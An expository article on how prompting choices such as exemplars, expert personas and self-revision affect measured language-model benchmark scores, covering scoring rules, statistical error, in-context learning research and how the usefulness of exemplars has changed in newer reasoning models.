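# Examples, Expert Personas and Repeated Revision as Ways of Eliciting AI Capability: Measured Effects and Limits

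## Capability, performance and elicitation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece (a token) at a time. People test these models with sets of questions that have known answers. Companies may use the percentage a model gets right to decide whether to buy it, and developers may use it to judge whether the model is safe to release. That percentage depends partly on how the tester asks the questions. Elicitation means changing a trained model's prompts, settings or tools so that a test shows more of what the model can do.

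A tester can use three elicitation methods just by typing prompts. The first is to put solved examples, called exemplars, before the real question. The second is to give the model an expert persona with an instruction such as "You are an expert chemist". The third is to have the model review its answer and try again. The meaning of a gain from any of these methods depends on what a test score measures.

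### What goes into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond, a common one, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. People with a PhD in the right field answer about 65% correctly. Skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with half an hour per question and web access. Random guessing would get 25% on average.

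A model's score on a test depends on the prompt, the number of attempts and the scoring rule as well as on the model, so a tester can change the score substantially without changing the model.

A scoring rule alone can push a model's score below chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that an older model called Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% on GPQA Diamond over 16 runs, while guessing would average 25%. Epoch's scoring program gave credit only for correct answers written in the form "Answer: B", and Yi often formatted its answers incorrectly.

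The number of attempts matters because a model's answers vary from one try to the next. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each GPQA Diamond question 100 times and scored the same answers under three rules. When a question counted as passed only if all 100 answers were right, GPT-4o beat guessing by 5 points, too little to distinguish from no difference. The margin was 11 points when 90 right answers were required and 22 when a bare majority was enough. A much looser rule, pass@k, gives credit if at least one of k attempts is correct.

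In the same experiment, removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points under the all-100 standard. The drop was only 1.5 points, well within noise, when a majority of right answers was enough, although Meincke and colleagues conclude that formatting matters consistently. So the instruction seems to have made GPT-4o steadier without much changing which questions it usually got right. The experiment also compared "Please answer" with "I order you to answer". The choice of wording changed scores on individual questions by as much as 60 points, but in both directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out over the whole set.

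GPT-4o predates the general switch to reasoning models, and that switch changed how much prompt wording matters. Testers used to ask models for a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning written before the answer, typically with the words "think step by step". Reasoning models are trained to produce long reasoning before they answer, without being asked. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes runs of gpt-oss, an OpenAI reasoning model, on GPQA Diamond under several prompts and temperatures (the temperature sets how much chance goes into picking each token). The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

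The standard error is the usual measure for judging whether a difference like that between 74% and 80% is real. It is roughly the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would average over an unlimited number of similar questions. For a true success rate $p$ and $n$ questions, it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With $p = 0.77$ and $n = 198$, it is about 0.03, or 3 percentage points, so 74% and 80% are each only one standard error from their midpoint of 77%. Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant and saw about as much variation when it repeated a single setup.

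Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued for routinely reporting margins of error, but testers can still get them wrong. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting a statistics library, warns that when a test samples the same question repeatedly, the correct standard error can be more than three times the naive one, which treats each attempt as a separate question. Applying the library's statistics to one public ranking of models showed that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

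Some gaps are too wide for that explanation. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because scores are often published without the prompt and temperature. The problem looks smaller now, at least on this benchmark. In a later comparison, Epoch found no significant difference between developers' figures and its own for any of the top models it checked.

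### Capability and performance

Performance is what a model did in one test. Capability is harder to define. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) uses the example of a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill. Similarly, a poor prompt can make a language model fail at a task it is capable of doing.

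A single wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists some ordinary reasons for a single failure: the question was ambiguous, the model made a chance error on that run, or the scoring program misread the answer. The paper instead infers capability from patterns across many similar questions.

Definitions of capability differ in which prompts they count. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a model as having a capability if its average score, over both questions and prompts, is significantly above some threshold and remains so under small changes in wording. Harding and Sharadin attribute to most practitioners the more generous view that a model can do something if it does so reliably under some set of conditions, including the prompt.

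Suppose a model scores 90% with one wording out of ten and 30% with each of the other nine, for an average of 36%. It lacks the capability by the averaging definition with a threshold of 50%, but has it by the generous definition. I would not call either verdict wrong in general, because an office whose staff type the first wording that comes to mind will get roughly the average, while a person who spends a week trying different wordings will find the one that works.

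The generous definition has a flaw, which Harding and Sharadin show with a toy prompt. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but this doesn't show that it can add, because the prompt supplied the answer. They propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried" (the quotation marks are theirs), which excludes success by coincidence. For practical testing, it also helps to define a capability as what a model can do on a kind of task under some stated effort to elicit it. A claim that a model "can solve 80% of these problems" is incomplete unless it states what was done to get that result.

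### Why evaluators elicit, and how it misleads

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025), from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, defines elicitation experiments as those that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, in order to understand its capability profile as well as possible. The institute is mainly concerned about underestimating a model, since a plain prompt may not reveal an ability that a determined user would find. It cites research in which elicitation raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

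Elicitation matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it is incapable of serious harm. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out that someone may discover a better elicitation technique after release, when the model is already in wide use without the safeguards it needed. They cite work from 2024 that raised scores on a test of cyberattack skills up to twentyfold. Part of that gain came from access to tools, so the figure does not measure the effect of prompting alone. They think elicitation should match the effort a motivated bad actor would make, but they leave open how much testing effort that requires.

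In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published its *Best Practice* for automated tests. Its definition of elicitation starts much like the British one but adds that elicitation "does not always mean trying to assess the upper-bound of capabilities". The evaluator should elicit the level of performance relevant to what the test is meant to measure. For a bank choosing a customer-service assistant, that is performance under the prompts the bank will really use. A score that took three weeks of prompt-writing would not suit the bank, though it might be useful to a government assessing the worst case for cyberattacks.

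The Network also warns that testers can underestimate or overestimate a model's ability. Default settings can hide what the model can do, and elicitation can overfit, producing a prompt that works on the test questions and little else. Anyone who tries forty wordings and reports the best one has partly selected for luck, so the Network wants testers to choose prompts on separate data. A prompt that contains part of the answer, as the 57 prompt did, can also make a model look more capable than it is.

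### Prompting and its neighbours

Exemplars, personas and revision are a small part of what people call elicitation. Shah and colleagues also include fine-tuning, which is further training that makes lasting changes to the model's weights, its internal numbers. Exemplars affect a model only while they remain in its input. Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its weights and architecture, so they would count a fine-tuned model as a different model and a prompt as only a condition under which the original model runs.

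Tool use gives the model outside information, such as a calculator's result or a web page. It usually comes with a scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it the tools. Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold on one coding benchmark made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model. Prompt wording made a much smaller difference for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond.

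Many reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they write before answering. The setting can change while the prompt stays the same, and it can also fail to take effect without anyone noticing. Epoch found that the setting never reached gpt-oss through one provider, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Higher effort and repeated revision both let a model write more before its final answer. A revised answer may therefore be better than a quick first answer because of the extra writing, and a fair test has to account for that.

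### One question under four prompts

Meincke and colleagues reproduce a GPQA question that shows what each kind of prompt adds. Two quantum states last for 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. Which energy difference would let an observer clearly tell them apart: (A) 10⁻⁹, (B) 10⁻¹¹, (C) 10⁻⁸ or (D) 10⁻⁴ electronvolts?

The shorter a state's lifetime, the more uncertain its energy. The uncertainty is about ħ (a constant, 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds) divided by the lifetime, which gives 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state. Only (D) is larger than this uncertainty.

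| Prompt | What the tester adds | New information about the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "Give the letter of the correct answer." | None |
| Two exemplars | Two other questions about lifetimes and energies, with worked solutions | The method, and a layout to copy |
| Expert persona | "You are an expert in quantum physics." | None beyond the subject, which is obvious from the question |
| Check and revise | After the first answer: "Check your work and correct any mistake." | None; the model has its own first answer to reread |

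The plain prompt is the baseline against which a tester compares other prompts, but it can already contain a favourable description of the model. The reference prompt for GPQA, for example, opens by calling the model "a very intelligent assistant", so a tester who adds a physicist persona to it is comparing one favourable description with another. Meincke and colleagues found no evidence that removing the line noticeably changed the average score, but readers still need to know what the baseline contained to interpret any reported gain.

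How much of the solution exemplars reveal depends on their content. For example, an exemplar might calculate the energy uncertainty of a state lasting 10⁻¹² seconds by dividing ħ by the lifetime to get 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. A model that could not otherwise have started a test question of the same kind could then copy the procedure. A correct answer would show that the model can apply a method from an example, which is a useful ability but different from already having the method. Two cell biology exemplars with only letters for answers would give the model little more than the format.

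The persona contains no physics. If it reliably turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model must already have had what it needed, and the new wording made it more likely to give the right answer. The same is true of the request to check and revise, provided the tester sends it after every answer, right or wrong. A tester who sends it only after wrong answers reveals that the model's first choice was incorrect, which leaves three options instead of four.

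## What examples in a prompt tell a model

A trained language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Examples in the prompt change this text but not the model's weights. An operation called attention lets the computation at each token use results from earlier tokens. By the end of the question, the model's internal state therefore depends on the examples as well as the question.

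Researchers call this effect in-context learning and count examples in "shots". A zero-shot prompt has none, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has hundreds or more.

Suppose a prompt for labeling film reviews contains the examples "The plot drags. Sentiment: Negative" and "A joy from start to finish. Sentiment: Positive". These examples show the answer format (one word after a colon), the two possible labels, the kind of input (short opinions about films), and the rule that praise is labeled "Positive" and complaints "Negative". An example for an arithmetic problem could also show a way of reasoning by writing out the steps. Experimenters can find out which of these features a model uses by corrupting one and leaving the rest intact.

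### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested how much it matters whether exemplars are labelled correctly. They gave six language models, the largest of them GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, classification and multiple-choice questions from 26 datasets, usually with 16 exemplars. They compared exemplars that all had correct labels with exemplars labelled at random, so that "A joy from start to finish" might be marked Negative. Random labels lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

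With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so randomly labeled examples still follow the rule some of the time. Min and colleagues therefore also tried examples whose labels were all wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain from examples on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no examples.

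Spoiling the other parts usually did more damage:

| What the exemplars no longer show | How Min and colleagues removed it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Random labels | Loss of 0 to 5 points |
| The set of possible answers | Random English words as labels | Loss of 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label |
| The kind of input | Sentences from an unrelated collection of text | Loss of 3 to 16 points in three of four setups |
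| The pairing of input and answer | Inputs alone, or labels alone | About as bad as no exemplars, or worse |

Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned from ordinary text to associate praise with the label "positive", and that the examples mostly showed them which of their existing abilities to use.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) repeated the experiment in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* and reached a different conclusion about the labels. They measured the probability a model gave the right answer as well as whether it ranked that answer first. If random labels cut the probability of "Positive" from 95% to 60%, accuracy stays the same even though the model is much less confident. The largest model they tested, LLaMA-2-70B, did worse on the probability measure with random labels on all nine of their tasks.

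They also found that wrong labels did more damage with more exemplars and larger models. The 2022 experiment had mostly used 16 exemplars and models with fewer than 20 billion weights. On some of its tasks, the models may have scored close to chance even with correct labels, in which case wrong labels could not lower their scores much. Min and colleagues had also reported one loss of nearly 14 points, for GPT-J on a financial news dataset.

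A model with no prior knowledge of the task has to rely on the labels in the prompt. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes a small network trained from scratch on an artificial two-way classification task. Its accuracy was 78.3% with correct labels in the context and 49.6%, about chance, with shuffled labels. Min's models could do without correct labels to the extent that they had already learned the rule for assigning them.

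### Flipped labels

Reversed labels, unlike random ones, give a model a consistent rule to follow. Because that rule contradicts what the model learned in training, reversing the labels tests whether it follows the examples or its training. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the prompt's examples, with 16 examples per class, and scored the answers against the original labels. A model that followed the examples would therefore score below 50%.

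Small models hardly changed their answers when the labels in the examples were reversed. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with normal examples to 22.5% when all the labels were reversed. Wei and colleagues concluded that large models can override what they learned in training and small ones cannot.

Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of this claim. In their tests, smaller models also moved towards the reversed rule, and even large models remained much less certain of reversed labels than of normal ones, a gap that had stopped narrowing by the time the prompt was full. The text-davinci-002 figures are compatible with this. The model scored 22.5% on the original labels, so it followed the reversed rule 77.5% of the time, compared with 90.3% for the normal rule. However, the models in both papers had room for only short prompts. In later many-shot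 tests, much longer prompts did overcome preferences from training.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models less likely to follow examples with reversed labels. When all the labels in the examples were reversed, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models, measured against the correct labels, fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never fell below chance. But the tuned models were better at learning labels with no prior meaning. When Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", the smallest tuned model beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6 points.

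### Rules that a model cannot know beforehand

The foo/bar test only renames categories that a model may already have. Kossen and colleagues wanted a rule that was certainly not in the training data, so they showed models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who sent each one. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved as examples were added. Examples can therefore teach a model something new, at least for a simple distinction like this one.

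In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested how well such rules carry over to new cases, giving GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two open models nine formal tasks written in arbitrary symbols. One task was to decide whether a string of ones and zeros contains an even number of zeros, and another was to check whether a list of moves leads through a maze. On average, accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, many more than the handful usually given.

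On one yes-or-no maze task, models given exemplars but no instructions averaged 9% accuracy with two exemplars and 77% with a hundred. The 9% is far below what guessing would score because De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors, and two exemplars often failed to establish the format. Part of the improvement therefore came from the models learning the answer format.

Instructions hardly mattered when the prompt had enough examples. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the prompts did badly at first, but as examples were added they came close to the normal prompts or matched them.

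The gains shrank when the test questions differed statistically from the exemplars, for instance because a different random process had generated the strings. The decline was steepest for chain-of-thought prompts, on average more than three times as steep as for exemplars alone. De Wynter interprets this as evidence that models rely on regularities in the particular exemplars and only partly learn the rule. Peak accuracy also differed by as much as 31 points between closely related tasks, which supports the same interpretation.

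De Wynter defines learning strictly, requiring error to stay bounded whatever distribution the test questions come from. By that standard, in-context learning is a weak form of learning. Models passed Kossen's sender-identification test, but that test is much less demanding because its messages came from the same conversation as the examples.

### Worked solutions

Experiments on mathematics suggest that capable models learn less about method from exemplars with written-out reasoning than one would expect. Min and colleagues describe a follow-up by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), who attached reasoning from a different problem to each exemplar and saw performance drop significantly. Reasoning with wrong equations did less harm, so the relevance of the reasoning apparently mattered more than its correctness.

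Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that examples raised newer models' scores largely by making the final answers easier for scoring programs to extract. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, common scoring programs took the last number in the output as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer inside a box command, as instructed, and the programs misread it. Examples that ended in "So the answer is ..." led models to write answers that the programs could read.

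Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the scoring, exemplars no longer improved the results of strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series. Replacing half the words in the exemplars with "XXX" also made little difference, especially for the largest of these models. Older or weaker models, including LLaMA-2-7B, still benefited from exemplars, probably because the exemplars supplied steps that these models had trouble producing themselves.

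### Exemplars as evidence about the task

Many of these results make sense if exemplars work as evidence about which task the tester has in mind. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a mathematical theory. Bayesian inference means starting with a probability for each hypothesis and revising it as evidence arrives. Here the hypotheses are tasks:

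$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{tasks}} p(\text{answer} \mid \text{task, question}) \times p(\text{task} \mid \text{exemplars})$$

To get the probability of an answer, the model takes the answer's probability under each possible task, multiplies it by how likely that task is given the examples, and adds up the results.

Xie and colleagues trace this ability to the model's training text. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the next word better if it infers that the text is a biography. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was" allows the same kind of inference.

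To illustrate the sum with invented numbers, suppose the only two possible tasks are naming a person's nationality and naming their occupation. The probability that the model completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" is 0.9 if the task is nationality and 0 if it is occupation. Before seeing any examples, the model gives the nationality task a probability of 0.3 and the occupation task 0.7, so the overall probability of "Polish" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.27.

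Now let an exemplar like "Albert Einstein was German" be ten times as probable under the nationality task as under the occupation task. The odds of nationality were 3 to 7, and one exemplar makes them 30 to 7, which is a probability of 0.81. The probability of "Polish" rises to 0.73. A second model starts out 98% sure of nationality, perhaps because the instructions asked for it:

| Exemplars | Unsure model: nationality | Unsure model: "Polish" | Sure model: nationality | Sure model: "Polish" |
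|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.9998 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.90 | above 0.9999 | 0.90 |

The first example adds 46 points for the model that is uncertain about the task and less than two for the one that is certain. Neither model can exceed 0.9, which is its skill at the task once it has identified what the task is. In this account, examples can't raise that skill. If adding examples produces no gain, the model may already have identified the task, and the remaining errors need a different remedy.

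In the theory, the weight of a wrong task is multiplied by $e^{nr}$ after $n$ exemplars, where $r$ is a negative number that measures how much worse the wrong task explains each exemplar. In the example, $r$ is the natural logarithm of 1/10, about −2.3. Xie and colleagues prove that the right task outweighs the others as exemplars accumulate, provided that it was among the tasks in training and is distinct enough from them. It must be distinct because prompts are odd text. Biographies rarely go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and the evidence about the task in each exemplar has to be strong enough to overcome that oddity.

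The theory helps to explain why random labels do so little harm, since a list of film reviews is evidence that the task concerns reviews, whatever the labels are. It can also explain how models adapt to reversed labels. If a model gives the reversed task a prior probability of one in a million, it needs about six exemplars, each ten times as probable under that task as under the usual one, to reach even odds. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) interprets models' adaptation to reversed labels as this kind of Bayesian updating. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) used a separate proof to reach a similar view, that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one.

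The Bayesian account fits real models only loosely. Xie and colleagues assume that documents come from a simple random process and that the model has learned it perfectly, and their supporting experiments used small networks and artificial text. Simple Bayesian updating on independent examples would give the same result in any order. Kossen and colleagues tested this by showing models equal numbers of normal and reversed labels, and the models favoured whichever kind came last. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports separate evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner would satisfy. Roughly, this property requires that a forecaster's predictions not drift on average as it simulates further data from its own forecasts.

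The Bayesian account also has difficulty with rules that are really new, such as how to tell two strangers' messages apart. It can explain them by assuming that training covered a very broad family of tasks that includes them, but the broader the family, the less the account predicts and the harder it is to distinguish identifying a task from learning it. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, suggest that giving rare cases more weight in the training data makes it easier for a model to select the right task under changed conditions, but harder for it to generalise from a few examples.

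### What happens inside the network

The Bayesian account describes what a model's output should look like, but not how the network produces it. One proposed mechanism is the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Induction heads are a type of attention head, one of the many small units that carry out attention. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Curie" came after "Marie" earlier in the text, the head makes "Curie" more likely the next time "Marie" appears.

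The main evidence is that these heads form quite suddenly during training, at about the time models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Disabling the heads in small models weakened this ability, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. Copying alone also doesn't explain how models use exemplars, because a new review has not appeared before and its correct label depends on its meaning. The researchers suggested that some heads match similar items as well as identical ones.

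Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed another explanation, the task vector, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They ran a model on exemplars of a task, such as pairing countries with capitals, and copied the list of numbers in a middle layer at the end of the prompt. They then inserted it while the model processed a new country with no exemplars, and the model tended to give the capital. So for simple tasks, a network can compress its exemplars into one signal that works roughly as an instruction to do the task. This fits well with the idea that a model uses exemplars to identify a task, though it doesn't establish that every task can be compressed this way.

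Researchers haven't settled on one mechanism for in-context learning. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) lists accounts in which the network does something like further training internally, chooses among learned algorithms, or runs no algorithm at all. It also cites evidence that networks trained to do least-squares regression from examples fail when the kind of prompt changes, which wouldn't happen if they were really running least squares. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, place in-context learning somewhere between memorising the training text and carrying out an independent symbolic algorithm.

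### Why order and choice matter

The same exemplars can give very different results in a different order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. Rearranging one prompt could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%, near the best systems of the time. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues studied order in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) and found effects of up to 30% in some models, according to Dwivedi and Soni (2026) in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*. The choice of exemplars had similarly large effects in early models. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) reports performance ranging from almost random to comparable with the best systems.

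Zhao and colleagues traced much of this instability to three biases in GPT-3.

Majority-label bias is a model's tendency to give answers that appear often in the prompt. When the prompt contains a single example, the model often repeats that example's label, which explains why one example can be worse than none. When GPT-3 completed facts after seeing four examples, half of its answers repeated one of the example answers, although a repeat was correct only about a quarter of the time.

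Recency bias is a model's tendency to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt, and it can be stronger than the bias towards the most frequent answer. When a prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

GPT-3 tends to answer with words that are frequent in ordinary text. This common-token bias comes from training, so it is present even when the prompt contains no examples. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist".

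All three biases mostly shift the model's probabilities towards one label. For one prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 would have reached 94% accuracy if the probability threshold for "Positive" had been 0.68 instead of the usual 0.5. The model could separate good reviews from bad ones, but its score was lower because the threshold was too low.

Normally a tester would need extra labelled data to find a better line. Contextual calibration, the remedy that Zhao and colleagues proposed, avoids this by measuring the bias on an input that means nothing:

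1. Keep the instructions and exemplars as they are, and put "N/A" where the new review would go.
2. Record the model's probability for each label. An unbiased model would give 50% to each. In the paper's example GPT-3 gave 61.8% to "Positive", leaving 38.2% for "Negative".
3. For each real review, divide the probability of each label by the figure recorded for that label.
4. Choose the label with the larger result.

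Without correction, a review that the model scores as 58% positive and 42% negative is labelled "Positive". After the division, "Positive" has 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94 and "Negative" has 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10, so the label becomes "Negative". In effect, the threshold for answering "Positive" has moved from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three meaningless inputs. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy less dependent on the prompt.

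The correction applies to only one prompt, so a tester has to repeat the first two steps after changing or reordering the examples. It also requires access to the label probabilities, which is simple when a model immediately answers with one word. A reasoning model's answer depends on the text it has just written, so no single number describes how strongly the prompt biases the answer toward a label.

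### Whether newer models are as sensitive

Some of the old sensitivities look much weaker in later models. De Wynter tested prompts with up to a hundred exemplars and found that shuffling them changed average accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o also did at least as well on average when every exemplar was labelled "no" as when the labels were mixed. Half of the test answers were "yes", so a strong bias toward the majority label would have lowered that score sharply. Cheng and colleagues found that strong models did little or no better with exemplars chosen by elaborate methods than with no exemplars. However, the earlier sensitivities appeared mostly in classifying ordinary text, while De Wynter's tasks were artificial and Cheng's were mathematical.

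Some recent models' scores on that kind of task still vary widely with the number of examples. Dwivedi and Soni asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, giving them between zero and eight examples. They scored the models by macro F1, which balances missed articles against wrongly included ones and counts every topic equally. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 with no examples to 0.64 with two, then recovered to 0.78 with eight. Llama 4 Scout, released in 2025, fell from 0.88 to 0.69 with one example. Gemini Flash Lite stayed between 0.89 and 0.92 throughout.

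Under the Bayesian account, a model that already does well without exemplars should gain little from them, which fits Gemini's results but not a fall of 27 points. Zhao's majority-label bias is a likelier explanation for the fall, since two exemplars can cover at most two of the four topics, and the recovery came with more exemplars, when all the topics could appear. Recency may also have contributed, but Dwivedi and Soni always arranged the exemplars by topic, so they did not measure the effect of order. Because they used only 200 articles and one fixed pool of exemplars, the exact sizes of these changes are less reliable than the finding that some models' scores vary widely and others' hardly vary.

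The question is open for reasoning models. De Wynter left them out and conjectured that they would do better on the formal tasks but still lose accuracy when the test questions differ from the examples. Dwivedi and Soni allowed only 20 tokens per answer, too few for visible reasoning. A model that works through an article before naming its topic might well be less influenced by the last label in the prompt, but neither experiment tested that.

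## How much examples help, from GPT-3 to reasoning models

Examples raised the scores of some early models by tens of percentage points, but they do little for many newer models and lower the scores of some. Part of this change is real, and the rest comes from how testers read the answers. Separating the two takes some arithmetic.

### The early gains

OpenAI's GPT-3 made prompting with examples the usual way to use a language model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with no examples, one example and several. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% without examples and 71.2% with several.

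On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, several examples raised the score from 76.2% to 86.4%. Brown and colleagues attributed this gain to format. A passage can continue in many ways, and fill-in-the-blank examples made it clear that the answer had to be exactly one word. A single example lowered the score to 72.5%, so an example could already hurt performance in 2020.

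Examples that gave only a question and an answer helped little with arithmetic word problems. In *Chain-of-thought prompting elicits reasoning in large language models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote out the reasoning in eight examples. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Google's PaLM scored 17.9% with question-and-answer examples and 56.9% with worked solutions. The worked solutions may have taught PaLM a method, or just led it to write out steps before answering.

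Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) separated these two possibilities in *Large language models are zero-shot reasoners*. They removed the worked examples and added the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised the GSM8K score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 10.4% to 40.7%, while eight worked examples raised it to 48.7%. One sentence with no mathematics in it therefore gave most of the benefit of worked examples, about 30 points out of 38.

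By 2024 some models could take in prompts as long as several books. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands of exemplars and found gains on many kinds of task, including translation, planning and mathematics. On one news summarisation task, however, quality fell once the prompt held more than about 50 exemplars. They also found that solutions written by the model itself, kept only if the final answer was correct, could work as well as human-written ones or better. This result helps explain why exemplars sometimes do harm.

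### Losses in reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori, Usuyama and colleagues tested it on medical exam questions. Their earlier method, Medprompt, had raised GPT-4's score on the MedQA test to 90.2% by combining carefully chosen examples, written-out reasoning and voting over several answers. The new model scored 96.0% with an ordinary prompt, and adding examples made it perform worse.

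The Chinese company DeepSeek reported the same problem in January 2025, in the paper that introduced its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek said that few-shot prompting consistently lowered R1's performance, and recommended that users simply describe the problem and the output format they want. The paper did not include a table of results to support this advice.

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of R1, from May 2025, on football shootouts in which two sides take five shots each. The model reads a commentary on every shot and names the winner, which requires only counting. Some versions have strange rules, such as a side scoring when it misses or the lowest total winning. Without examples, R1 was right in all 100 matches under each of seven sets of rules. With three solved matches in the prompt, it was right in 88 to 98 of them, depending on the rules.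 Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, the other reasoning model in the test, was right in all 100 without examples and in 94 to 100 with them.

The examples used the same rules as the test question and had correct answers, so they should not have hurt performance. R1 lost 2 points under the normal rules, which could be due to chance. It lost 12 points when misses scored, a drop too large to be chance.

The paper also reports that the average across all 14 models it tested fell from 94.6% to 81.8%, but this overstates the harm from examples. Albright and colleagues drew the few-shot questions from the half that the fewest models had answered correctly, so they were harder than the zero-shot questions. This difference probably doesn't explain R1's loss, because R1 had already solved the hard matches if all the models saw the same ones in the zero-shot test, as the selection procedure implies.

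The results may partly reflect a scoring problem, because the model had to put the winner's name inside curly brackets and the paper does not separate wrong winners from answers that the scoring program could not read. Not every model's score fell. GPT-4.1 mini, a non-reasoning model, rose from 78% to 98% under the rule that the lowest total wins.

### Stronger exemplars for mathematics

Non-reasoning models also stopped benefiting from examples, at least in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues tested the same eight examples that had tripled PaLM's score in 2022 and, after correcting the scoring, found that they no longer helped strong models. They then checked whether the examples were simply badly chosen.

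They compared seven ways of choosing eight examples, from random selection to published methods that favour long solutions or a varied set. On GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems, most of these did no better than using no examples. Changing the number of examples sometimes gave an advantage of around 0.2 points on GSM8K, but nearly every combination did worse than no examples on MATH.

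The exemplars might also have been too easy for a strong model to learn anything from them, so Cheng and colleagues replaced the solutions with ones written by two more capable models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. The new exemplars usually worked better than the traditional ones, and in a few cases they worked better than no exemplars. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, did slightly better on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with none. But exemplars from R1 did not lead the models to check and correct their own work the way R1 does.

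The zero-shot prompt in all these comparisons included the instruction "Please reason step by step", so the experiments show only that exemplars add little to that instruction. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares exemplars with a bare question.

### The same solutions scored at 3% and 87%

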